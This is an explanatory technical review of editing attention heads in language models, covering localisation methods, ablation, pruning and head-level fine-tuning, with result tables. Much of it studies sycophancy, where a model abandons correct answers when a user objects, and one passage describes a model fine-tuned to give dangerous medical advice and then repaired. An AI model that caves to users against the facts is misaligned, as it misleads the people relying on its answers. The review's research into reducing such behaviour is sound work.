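# Editing attention heads in language models: fine-tuning, low-rank updates, pruning and their cost to general capability

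## Attention heads and the ways to edit one

An attention head is one of the parallel units inside an attention layer of a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. A head gathers information from earlier tokens (the words and word fragments into which a model splits text) and adds a vector to the model's running representation of the current token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer with eight heads in each attention layer. The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads, and the largest, with 405 billion parameters, has 126 layers of 128, or 16,128.

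Editing an attention head means changing its weights or its output in a trained model while leaving all other weights unchanged. Researchers do this to alter one behaviour. If a few heads drive that behaviour, editing only those heads should leave the model's other abilities mostly intact. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained 64 of the 1,600 heads in Llama-2-13B so that the model would keep a correct answer when a user objected to it. They named the method supervised pinpoint tuning. In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) altered about 2% of the heads in several reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, because very short reasoning was associated with wrong answers. Most experiments use open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, since editing requires access to the weights.

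### What a head computes

A transformer holds one vector for each token position, called the residual stream, and updates it layer by layer. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both read the stream and add their output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added.

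Write $x_t$ for the stream at position $t$, a row of $d$ numbers. Three matrices belonging to head $h$ turn it into shorter rows of $d_h$ numbers, often 64 or 128:

$$q_t = x_t W_Q^h, \qquad k_t = x_t W_K^h, \qquad v_t = x_t W_V^h$$

These are the query, the key and the value. The query at position $t$ and the key at position $s$ together fix how much $t$ draws on $s$, and the value at $s$ is the content it draws:

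$$a_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_{s \le t}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad z_{h,t} = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s$$

The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ keeps the scores from growing with the size of the head. The head's output $z_h$ (omitting the position index) is a weighted average of value vectors. It has only $d_h$ entries, so the output matrix $W_O$ maps it back to the width of the residual stream.

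Vaswani and colleagues wrote this last step as one operation: join the outputs of all $H$ heads end to end and multiply by $W_O$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that the same step is a sum. Cut $W_O$ into $H$ slices of $d_h$ rows, one slice per head, and

$$[z_1, z_2, \dots, z_H]\, W_O = \sum_{h=1}^{H} z_h W_O^h$$

The two sides are equal, but the joined form runs faster on hardware. The sum makes it possible to edit a single head, because a change to $z_h$ or $W_O^h$ changes only one term and leaves the weights and outputs of the layer's other heads unchanged. Elhage and colleagues also distinguish two functions within a head: $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions it attends to, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it moves from them. An edit to $W_O^h$ therefore leaves that head's attention weights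 unchanged for a given input.

This independence holds only within a layer. An edit in layer 10 of 40 changes the stream that the next 30 layers receive. Those layers pass it through softmaxes and MLPs, which are not additive, so their unedited heads will also produce different outputs. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads erase information from earlier layers by adding its negative to the stream. Weakening such a head could disturb any later component that uses the same part of the stream, whatever behaviour the edit targeted.

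### Heads that share keys and values

In many newer models, heads share key and value matrices. To generate each new token, the hardware has to load the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens, which is slow. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, proposed grouped-query attention to reduce this loading. Each head keeps its own queries, but each group of heads shares one set of keys and one set of values. They converted T5-XXL, a Google language model, to eight groups and continued its training for 5% of the original run. Its average score across their tasks fell from 47.2 to 47.1, and the time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds. With a single set of keys and values for all heads, the model took 0.24 seconds per sample but scored 46.6.

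Grouped-query attention is now the usual design, as *HydraHead* (2026) notes. Mistral 7B (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, so four query heads share each key-value head. The layer's output is still a sum over query heads, as *TransMLA* (2025) writes out in full. Each query head still has its own attention weights, $z_h$ and slice of $W_O$.

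In grouped-query attention, an edit to the keys or values affects every head that shares them. Training $W_K$ or $W_V$ for one Mistral-7B head would also alter three others. Chen and colleagues therefore trained all four matrices in Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, which use full attention, but only the query and output slices in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, which use the grouped form.

### Edits as operations on the formula

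Nearly all the edits in the literature are versions of five operations. The last column of the table gives the number of values to be learned or chosen for one head of Llama-2-13B, where $d$ is 5,120 and $d_h$ is 128.

| Edit | Operation | Numbers per head |
|---|---|---|
| Train the head's matrices | gradient steps on $W_Q^h, W_K^h, W_V^h, W_O^h$ | 2,621,440 |
| Add a constant | $z_h \leftarrow z_h + b_h$ | 128 |
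| Project out a direction | $W_O^h \leftarrow W_O^h (I - u^\top u)$ | 5,120 |
| Scale | $z_h \leftarrow g\, z_h$ | 1 |
| Remove | $z_h \leftarrow 0$ | 0 |

Training a head's weights gives the most freedom, because it can change both where the head attends and what it writes. Adding a constant $b_h$ to the head's output is much more limited. Since $W_O^h$ is linear, this adds the same vector, $b_h W_O^h$, to the residual stream at every position where the edit is active, whatever the text. *LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) learns such constants from a few hundred examples.

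Projection removes the part of a head's output that lies along $u$, a unit-length row vector that marks a direction in the residual stream, such as the direction that Sun and colleagues associate with short reasoning. The rest of the output stays the same. The effect depends on the text, because the edit changes nothing on inputs where the original head's output has no component along $u$.

A scaling factor $g$ between 0 and 1 weakens a head without removing it (soft pruning), and a factor above 1 amplifies it. Yin and colleagues use a separate factor for each entry of $z_h$ to choose which heads receive a constant. Setting $g = 0$ removes the head. Researchers also remove heads temporarily as a diagnostic, which is called ablation. They often do this by replacing $z_h$ with its average over a set of prompts instead of zero, which removes the variation between prompts but keeps the head's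 typical contribution.

Writing the projection, scaling or removal into $W_O^h$ makes the edit permanent without changing the model's shape or speed. A constant needs a separate bias term, because a matrix always maps a zero vector to zero.

The projection is also the simplest example of a low-rank change. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can span. Projecting out $u$ changes the slice by $-(W_O^h u^\top)u$, a column times a row, and every such product has rank one. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a general fine-tuning method that works with changes of this type. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix $W_0$ and train only an update $BA$, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one:

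$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}, \quad r \ll \min(d,k)$$

$B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unedited model. After training, the product can be added to the original weights. At rank 16, the update to a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix has 163,840 trainable parameters instead of 26.2 million.

LoRA limits the rank of a weight change, while head-level editing limits which heads change. A rank-16 update to the whole of $W_O$ generally alters the slices of all 40 heads in the layer. Retraining one head's slice can change $W_O$ by a matrix of rank up to 128, but it leaves the other 39 slices unchanged. The two methods can be combined by applying low-rank updates only to chosen heads.

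### How many weights an edit touches

Llama-2-13B has 40 layers and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide, according to *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (2023). That is the layout which Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, gave for the earlier 13-billion-parameter model, with 40 heads per layer. Each head is therefore 5,120 / 40 = 128 numbers wide, and its four matrices hold

$$4 \times 5120 \times 128 = 2{,}621{,}440$$

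weights. Chen and colleagues' 64 heads come to 168 million, about 1.3% of the model's 13.0 billion. The same heads are 4% of all heads. The two percentages differ because all 1,600 heads together hold only about a third of the model's weights; most of the others sit in the MLPs.

Mistral-7B is 4,096 wide and also has heads of size 128, but only the query and output slices belong to a single head. That makes 2 × 4,096 × 128 = 1,048,576 weights per head and 33.6 million for the 32 heads that Chen and colleagues trained, or just under 0.5% of the model's 7.24 billion. The same edit can therefore look much larger or smaller depending on whether a report gives the share of heads, the share of weights or the count of trained numbers. Adding a constant to 64 heads of Llama-2-13B takes 8,192 numbers, about 20,000 times fewer than training those heads, though both edits affect 4% of the model's heads.

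None of these counts shows how far the model's behaviour has moved. For that, two measures recur. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token on a text, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 corresponds to an even guess among ten tokens, and lower is better. KL divergence instead compares the edited model with the original. If $p$ and $q$ are their probabilities for the next token,

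$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{w} p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

which is zero when the two agree on every token and grows as they part. Reversing $p$ and $q$ gives a different number, so a comparison between papers has to use the same order. Chen and colleagues average the divergence over 1,000 web texts, each cut to at most 128 tokens. Both measures describe ordinary text on average, and a model can lose a particular skill, such as arithmetic, without much movement in either.

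### The redundant heads of 2019

Two papers from May 2019 did much to create interest in treating the head as a unit. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, added an on/off switch to each term of the sum and turned heads off in trained models without retraining them. In an English–French translation model, removing heads one at a time made a statistically significant difference to translation quality for only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, the part that processes the source sentence. In four of those cases, the translations improved.

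They then ranked heads by how strongly the loss responded to the switch and removed them, starting with the lowest-ranked. They could remove 20% of the heads from the translation model before the damage became noticeable, and 40% from BERT, a Google model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply. Some layers needed more than one head. When the last layer that links the source and translation was left with only its best head, BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, fell by 13.56 points from 36.05.

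In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) multiplied each encoder head of an English–Russian model by a learned gate, penalised open gates, and kept training the encoder while the gates closed. This removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lowered BLEU by 0.15. On film subtitles, an easier task, it removed 44 heads and lowered BLEU by 0.25. These figures are not comparable with those of Michel and colleagues, because continued training lets the remaining heads make up for the missing ones. The last heads to be removed mostly had a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object.

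Later theory also suggests that some heads can be removed, at least in simplified settings. The mathematical model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) needs only about one head per hidden feature. But *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) reports from more recent experiments that a head's contribution can depend on the context and on other heads, so its importance is not fixed.

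The 2019 results encouraged editing individual heads for two reasons. First, if heads differ so much in importance and some have specific functions, it is worth searching for the ones that cause an unwanted behaviour. Second, changing a few percent of a network's heads looks safe if a fifth of them can be removed without visible harm.

The second reason also makes the evidence harder to interpret. A network with that much spare capacity might tolerate an edit to almost any 64 heads, so finding little harm would be weak evidence that the researchers had picked the right ones. The harm they find also depends on the test. Michel and colleagues cautioned that their results held for specific and rather small test sets. The effects of removing a head correlated across two domains (above 0.5), but both domains tested the same task. A language model in general use has many more abilities to lose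 than a translation system does, so each kind of edit should be judged by what it changes besides its target.

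## Finding the heads behind a behaviour

Researchers usually choose which heads to edit through localisation, in which they score every head for its part in the behaviour and take the highest-scoring ones. Some scores measure only a correlation, which is how much a head's output differs between texts where the behaviour occurs and texts where it doesn't. Others measure how changing a head's output affects the model's answer. Researchers measure the direct effect by keeping all other heads' outputs at their original values, and the total effect by letting later heads respond to the change.

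### Path patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to explain how GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, predicts the right name at the end of a sentence. For example, if Mary and John go to a shop and John hands over a drink, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Chen and colleagues applied path patching to sycophancy, here meaning that a model drops a correct answer because the user doubts it.

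The method needs pairs of prompts that differ only in what triggers the behaviour. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question and the same answer from the model. In the reference prompt $X_r$ the user then writes "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and in the counterfactual prompt $X_c$ "I do think that's right. Are you sure?". For each head $h$, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every head.
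2. Run it on $X_r$ again, but give $h$ the output it had on $X_c$. All other heads keep their stored outputs from $X_r$, while the MLPs recompute.
3. Compare the logits for the next token (the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities) with those of the original run.

Chen and colleagues reduced the logits to one number, the share that goes to the first word of an apology as opposed to the first word of "Yes, I'm sure". The head's score is the relative change in that share, averaged over many pairs:

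$$F = \frac{y_{\text{Apologies}}}{y_{\text{Apologies}} + y_{\text{Yes}}}, \qquad s_h = \mathrm{mean}\left[\frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{original}}}{F_{\text{original}}}\right]$$

A strongly negative score means the head's response to the user's doubt had been making the model more likely to apologise. This effect is direct because the other heads cannot respond to the change, which reaches the output only through the residual stream and the MLPs.

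In Llama-2-13B, patching head 35 of layer 31 lowered the share by 5.1%, and patching head 39 of layer 16 lowered it by 3.8%. About 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect. The cutoff of 64 heads came from training different numbers of heads and comparing the results, so it reflects how many were useful to train. At the last token before the reply, those 64 heads put an average of 0.46 of their attention on the user's challenge, compared with 0.15 for the other heads.

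Chen and colleagues then knocked out the heads one after another, starting with the highest-ranked. The rate at which the model apologised after a correct answer fell from 100% to 18%. Its accuracy after the challenge rose from 30% to 40% or 44% (the paper gives both figures), compared with 49% before any challenge. Knocking out heads gives better evidence than the scores, because it measures what the model writes and lets later heads respond.

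The scan can still miss heads that matter, because it covered only the direct route from each head to the output. A head that detects the user's doubt and passes that information to other heads would score close to zero. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found heads that act through other heads by repeating the procedure with a different target. After locating three heads that copy the right name to the output, they patched the paths into those heads' queries and found four earlier heads that stop the copying heads from attending to the wrong name.

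The measure $F$ has weaknesses too. It detects only one form of giving way, a reply that starts with "Apologies". It also depends on the absolute size of the logits. If a head raises two positive logits by the same amount, the relative probability of the two words stays the same, but $F$ moves towards one half. Wang and colleagues used the difference between the two logits, which avoids this problem.

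### Zero and mean ablation

Ablation replaces a head's output with a fixed value, recomputes the rest of the model, and scores the head by how much the answer changes. It needs no second prompt for each case. The score measures the head's total effect, but its size depends on the replacement value.

Setting a head's output to zero is the simplest way to ablate it. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on the head's average output as a constant offset. They instead replaced the output with its mean over a set of prompts. The choice of prompts determines what the ablation tests. In every sentence of the name task, one name occurs twice, and the model uses this repetition. A mean over those sentences would have preserved information about the repetition, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Chen and colleagues likewise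 averaged over the counterfactual prompts, in which the user agrees with the model.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different replacement values on a common scale. Take a single number inside the model that equals $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a' - a$. Replacing it with $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

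The original value has a dose of 1, the midpoint 0, and a full swap to the partner's value −1. If the value is 5 on the original prompt and 3 on its partner, setting it to zero is a dose of −4, far beyond anything either prompt produces. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be large for a pair whose values differ only slightly, because even a small error in the mean is large relative to that difference. Ahmad and colleagues worked with single directions, mostly MLP neurons, in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the arithmetic applies equally to any component of a head's output, so two heads with the same ablation score may have received very different doses.

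A third option is resampling, which replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts and found that the effect varied so much between prompts that the method needs a fairly large sample.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a head's output. For sycophancy the label is whether the model gave way:

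$$p(\text{gave way}) = \sigma(w \cdot z_h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The score is the probe's accuracy on examples it was not trained on. One pass through the model per example gives the outputs of all heads, so the only other computation is training and testing one small classifier per head. Inference-time intervention, described in its own section below, adds constants to head outputs and selects its heads this way.

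A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present in the head's output, but later layers may not use it. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, tested this by pushing activations along the directions their probes had found. In Google's Gemma-3-4B, probes on the MLPs reached 97.3% accuracy. Yet pushing MLP outputs along the probe's direction lowered the model's post-challenge accuracy from 42.6% to 39.6%, while a random direction raised it to 45.1%. The same procedure on the heads with the most accurate probes raised it to 53.6%, against 42.7% for a random direction. In Llama-3.2-3B, editing the heads raised accuracy from 37.2% to 49.3%, while editing the MLPs raised it only to 39.8%.

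Probe accuracy was therefore useful for ranking heads in these two models, but a poor guide to which type of component to edit, because the difference between types appeared only under intervention.

### What a head writes

The next two methods look at what a head adds to the residual stream. The simpler one averages the head's contribution over a set of prompts and measures how far it points along a direction $u$ associated with the behaviour:

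$$s_h = \mathrm{mean}\left[z_h W_O^h\right] \cdot u$$

Sun and colleagues use a score of this type to select heads in ThinkEdit, which a later section describes. Computing the score for all heads takes one pass per prompt. But the score can be high for a head that makes the same contribution whether or not the behaviour occurs, and it can be zero for a head that influences the answer through its effect on other heads.

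If $u$ is the output direction of a word, the projection approximates the head's direct effect on that word. McGrath and colleagues compared this measure with ablation for whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model completing factual statements. For most prompts and layers, ablation showed a smaller effect than the projection did. They had expected a larger one, because removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. The two measures correlated poorly except in late layers. The same discrepancy can arise for single heads.

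Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, replaced the single direction with a dictionary of directions, one for each token in the vocabulary, taken from the language model's final matrix. Their algorithm collects a head's outputs over many prompts and picks the token direction that best matches them all. It then fits the outputs using that direction, subtracts the fit, and picks the direction that best matches what is left of the outputs. To find the heads for a concept, they limited the dictionary to a list of relevant words and usually ran 50 rounds. A head's score is the share of the variance in its outputs that the chosen directions explain.

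In Mistral-7B, this identified heads whose top words were nearly all months, nationalities or numbers. Basile and colleagues tested the ranking by reversing the sign of the selected heads' outputs. Reversing eight heads, 0.8% of the total, made the model noticeably worse at trivia questions whose answer is a country, while its performance on other questions declined more slowly. Reversing heads chosen by their average logit on country names, a version of the projection score, reduced performance on both groups of questions equally. Reversing randomly chosen heads from the same layers had no significant effect.

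They also used word lists to find heads that contribute to toxic text. Reversing 32 of these heads reduced the number of toxic responses to 66% of the original on one set of prompts and 49% on another. Reversing heads chosen by the projection score reduced it to 71% and 68%. The two methods worked about equally well when only eight heads were reversed.

The approach also worked on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that describes images. Reversing 16 heads removed almost all colour words from its captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. Multiplying the output of 32 such heads by five increased the number of colour words by more than 60%.

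The explained variance is only a correlation, and the evidence of an effect comes from the reversals. The method also depends on a good word list, which is easy to write for colours or countries but hard for giving way to a user, because that behaviour has no vocabulary of its own beyond a few phrases of apology.

### Cost and choice of method

Path patching and ablation need a separate run for every head. For the 1,600 heads of Llama-2-13B, that is about 1,600 passes per prompt. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effect from a gradient:

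$$s_h \approx \left(z_h(X_c) - z_h(X_r)\right) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_h}$$

One backward pass gives the gradient for all heads. The estimate based on it assumes that the answer responds linearly to changes in a head. According to *HydraHead*, this estimate is accurate enough to rank heads but not to measure the size of their effects. In the low-precision bf16 format, heads with different effects can also get the same score.

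| Method | Cost per prompt or pair | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Path patching | one forward pass per head | direct effect |
| Zero or mean ablation | one forward pass per head | total effect |
| Attribution patching | two forward passes, one backward | estimate of an effect |
| Linear probe | one forward pass, then a classifier per head | correlation |
| Projection on a direction | one forward pass | what the head writes on average |
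| Head Pursuit | one forward pass, then a fit per head | correlation with a word list |
| Learned scales or gates | a short training run | joint effect on the training objective |

The last row covers LoFiT's scales and the gates used for pruning, which later sections describe.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CauSM*, compared three methods of selecting heads by removing ten heads from Llama-2-7B-Chat and measuring how often it answered truthfully when the user hinted at an answer. The unedited model answered truthfully 40.2% of the time. Removing heads chosen by probes raised this to 44.7%, by path patching to 45.7%, and by learned weights, their own method, to 47.2%. For the least favourable wording of the hint, the unedited model scored 23.2% and the three edited models scored 23.8%, 25.4% and 31.0% respectively.

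All three selections therefore helped on average, and the choice of method mattered most in the worst case. On one test that challenged the model with "Are you sure?", path patching did slightly better than learned weights. Li and colleagues suggest this is because path patching selects heads using almost the same words. A set of heads found using one form of sycophancy may not be the best set for another.

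### Heads that act together

Li and colleagues also object that probes and path patching treat heads as independent. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer alone. Removing one changes nothing, so every head in both circuits scores zero, although removing both would destroy the behaviour. The opposite error occurs when two heads are both necessary. Each is then scored as responsible for the whole effect, and someone who edits the highest-scoring heads makes two edits where one would be enough.

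Removing a head can understate its contribution, because other heads may compensate. When Wang and colleagues removed all three of the heads that copy the name in GPT-2 small, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names shrank by only 5%. Eight other heads had taken over the copying, an effect later work calls self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows how to calculate its size. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct word, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues later observed it in a model trained without dropout.

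Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, showed that ordinary scores rank such backup heads poorly. Removing the three copying heads together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues then tested how well different scores rank the eight backups above the model's other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablating heads one at a time scored 0.60, and the best gradient method on the intact model scored 0.67.

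Their own method ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the three main heads already removed, and ranks heads by how much their effect grows. It scored 0.94 with about two passes per head. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so an editor has to know the main heads before using the method to find their backups.

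Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backups activate after a removal. They argue that many later components always oppose the main signal, in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal also removes the opposition, which looks like a repair. Of 81 later components they tested on true-or-false questions, 68 responded almost linearly as they weakened the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test also responded almost linearly, and all seven opposed the signal. The evidence for the larger models comes from one task and one answer position, and from components selected because they write words about truth or falsehood.

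Under both accounts, the effect of removing a head depends on what else is still in place, so the 64 heads with the highest individual scores need not be the most effective set of 64. Chen and colleagues partly address this with their knockout curve, which measures the effect of removing a growing set of heads. The curve shows that the set has a large joint effect, but it would not reveal a backup head missing from the ranking. Learned gates and combinatorial searches, covered in the section on removing heads, evaluate sets directly.

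### A search for a repair set

An exploratory study posted to an online forum in August 2026 built up a set of units one at a time, using a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned with a small LoRA update to give dangerous medical advice. The method adapts work on function vectors, which copies head outputs from a prompt that demonstrates a task into an unrelated prompt. The study instead copied outputs from the original model into the harmful one on the same prompt.

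The search covered 784 heads and 224 chunks of MLP neurons. It ranked them by how much the LoRA update had changed them, tested the top 200 individually, and discarded weak candidates and those that harmed answers to science questions. It then added the remaining heads and chunks one by one, keeping each only if it improved the whole set. The search ended with 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP chunks, even though the harmful training had modified the MLPs.

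With these 17 outputs copied over, the model gave safe answers to 27 of 36 new medical questions, compared with 3 for the harmful model and 30 for the original. Accuracy on the science questions stayed at 100%. On a multiple-choice measure, the 17 heads shifted the model towards safe answers by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random units. They also shifted answers to the science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so part of the gain may not be specific to medical advice.

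The first filter is questionable because how much training had changed a unit did not predict the unit's effect on behaviour (rank correlation −0.17). The 800 or so units that the search never tested may have included useful ones.

The same study looked for the source of sycophancy in an ordinary chat model. No single head that it tested in layer 19 changed the rate of sycophantic answers by more than 3 percentage points, but removing a set of nine heads and three MLP chunks lowered the rate from 97% to 78%. Probes identified layers about six later than those where interventions worked. The three highest-scoring units overall were heads in layer 0. Edits to these heads passed the science check but lowered the model's agreeableness, which they were not meant to change, from 99% to as little as 51%.

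The author asks readers to treat the numbers as worked examples. The study used one random seed, and a language model judged the medical answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the search appeared to fail until the author loosened the limit on side effects. Both models must also be kept in memory, because the author has not yet written the repair into the weights.

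## Fine-tuning only the selected heads

Supervised pinpoint tuning trains the heads with the highest path-patching scores and freezes the rest of the network. Chen and colleagues designed it to reduce sycophancy without the loss of general ability that often follows ordinary fine-tuning, and it worked well in their experiments on Llama-2. In later tests on newer models, there were much larger losses of general ability. The original comparisons also don't show how much of the method's advantage comes from choosing the right heads.

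### Training data and procedure

Chen and colleagues selected the top 32 heads in models of about 7 billion parameters, 64 in models of 13 or 14 billion, and 192 in models of 70 or 72 billion. In the Llama-2 models, these are 3 to 4% of all heads.

A head's weights are slices of larger matrices, so freezing whole matrices is not an option. The usual solution is to compute the gradient for the full matrix and multiply it by a mask. *From Parameters to Data* (2026), which combines head-level tuning with a selected subset of the training data, gives the rule as

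$$\nabla_{\theta^h} \mathcal{L} \leftarrow m_h \, \nabla_{\theta^h} \mathcal{L}$$

where $\theta^h$ are the weights of head $h$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, and $m_h$ is 1 for a selected head and 0 for any other. A zero gradient does not always keep a weight fixed, because many optimisers also shrink every weight slightly at each step. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, re-ran pinpoint tuning as a baseline and reset the masked entries after every step.

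The training dialogues use questions from four public datasets on general knowledge and mathematics. Each dialogue has a question, an answer, the user's challenge and a final reply. If the first answer is right, the reply explains and stands by it, and if it is wrong, the reply explains the correct answer and apologises. Without the dialogues that end in a correction, the model could learn to defend everything it says. Chen and colleagues had one language model write the explanations and some of the wrong answers, and had GPT-4 reword the challenges so that the fine-tuned model would not learn to respond to only one phrasing.

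Training Llama-2-13B took only 240 steps of 32 dialogues each, or 7,680 dialogues in all. Pinpoint tuning processed 9.7 dialogues per second, compared with 2.8 for full fine-tuning.

### Results on Llama-2 and Mistral

Chen and colleagues measured sycophancy in two ways, both restricted to questions that the model first answers correctly. Confidence is the share of these cases in which the model does not admit a mistake when challenged. Truthfulness is the share in which it keeps the right answer. For general ability they used StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The results for Llama-2-13B, in per cent except for the KL divergence, were:

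| Measure | Original | Full fine-tuning | Pinpoint tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.08 | 61.55 | 71.92 |
| Truthfulness | 18.89 | 84.06 | 86.72 |
| Accuracy before the challenge | 48.96 | 34.27 | 46.99 |
| Accuracy after the challenge | 30.34 | 32.12 | 47.55 |
| StrategyQA | 64.24 | 60.92 | 65.33 |
| GSM8K | 33.89 | 25.32 | 35.48 |
| HumanEval | 23.17 | 18.29 | 20.73 |
| KL divergence from the original | – | 0.0476 | 0.0026 |

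The original model abandoned 1,941 of its 2,393 correct answers when the user objected. In one example, it correctly named Everest as the world's highest mountain, then changed its answer to Chimborazo in Ecuador when challenged.

The accuracy results favour pinpoint tuning over full fine-tuning much more strongly than the truthfulness scores do. Pinpoint tuning lowered accuracy on the first answer by 2 points and raised accuracy after a challenge by 17. Full fine-tuning lowered first-answer accuracy by almost 15 points, so the tuned model was hardly more accurate after a challenge than the original. Its truthfulness score is still almost as good as pinpoint tuning's, but truthfulness only counts answers that were right to begin with, so it leaves out this loss.

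The same figures imply that both methods made the model less willing to change its answers in general, including when the user was right to object. The original model corrected about 41% of its wrong first answers when challenged, though some of these corrections were presumably lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. The proportion fell to about 13% after pinpoint tuning and about 5% after full fine-tuning, even though some of the training dialogues taught exactly this kind of correction.

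The other models improved too. Pinpoint tuning raised truthfulness from 23.66% to 91.26% in Llama-2-70B and from 63.58% to 84.69% in Mistral-7B, while full fine-tuning reached 86.12% and 78.45%, respectively. Some general-ability scores fell after pinpoint tuning. HumanEval dropped by 2.44 points in Llama-2-13B (four of the benchmark's 164 problems) and by 1.21 points in Llama-2-70B, and GSM8K dropped by 1.22 points in Llama-2-7B. These drops, and the similarly small gains on other tests, may be noise.

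Chen and colleagues repeated the path patching after training. The effect of head 39 in layer 16, one of the strongest in the original Llama-2-13B, had dropped from 3.77% to 0.64%. Training had therefore weakened the direct route that the scan measured.

They also trained a separate copy of the model on mathematics, using 64 heads selected for that purpose. Its GSM8K score rose from 33.89% to 43.52%. Averaging the weight changes from the two copies produced a model that scored 40.41% on GSM8K and 87.69% on truthfulness. It kept about two thirds of the gain in mathematics and lost nothing on sycophancy.

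### How many heads, and whether to add an MLP

Training more heads reduced sycophancy further, with diminishing returns:

| Heads trained | Confidence | Truthfulness | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 23.84 | 37.51 | 48.49 | 36.52 |
| 16 | 55.24 | 69.00 | 48.77 | 44.41 |
| 32 | 70.23 | 76.77 | 48.18 | 45.38 |
| 48 | 70.16 | 83.01 | 47.79 | 46.52 |
| 64 | 71.92 | 86.72 | 46.99 | 47.55 |

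Confidence levelled off at 32 heads, but truthfulness gained another 10 points between 32 and 64 heads and was still rising at the end of the sweep, although Chen and colleagues describe both sycophancy measures as levelling off at 32. The extra truthfulness came with a small loss of accuracy on the first answer, which declined slowly from 16 heads onwards.

When they also trained the one MLP with the largest direct effect, confidence rose to 75.82%, but accuracy fell from 46.99% to 43.58% before the challenge and from 47.55% to 43.86% after it. They concluded that tuning MLPs does more harm than tuning heads. Accuracy may also have fallen because they trained more than twice as many weights, since the MLP has about 212 million and the 64 heads together have 168 million. A fair test would compare adding the MLP with adding heads that have the same total number of weights.

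### LoRA, DARE and prompting

Full fine-tuning changes all 13 billion weights, so a comparison with it cannot separate the choice of heads from the small size of the edit. Chen and colleagues compared pinpoint tuning with three other methods on Llama-2-13B, which help to separate the two:

| Method | Confidence | Truthfulness | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.08 | 18.89 | 64.24 | 33.89 |
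| Full fine-tuning | 61.55 | 84.06 | 60.92 | 25.32 |
| DARE | 60.38 | 84.34 | 60.96 | 26.91 |
| LoRA, whole network | 70.04 | 79.66 | 65.98 | 37.91 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 71.92 | 86.72 | 65.33 | 35.48 |
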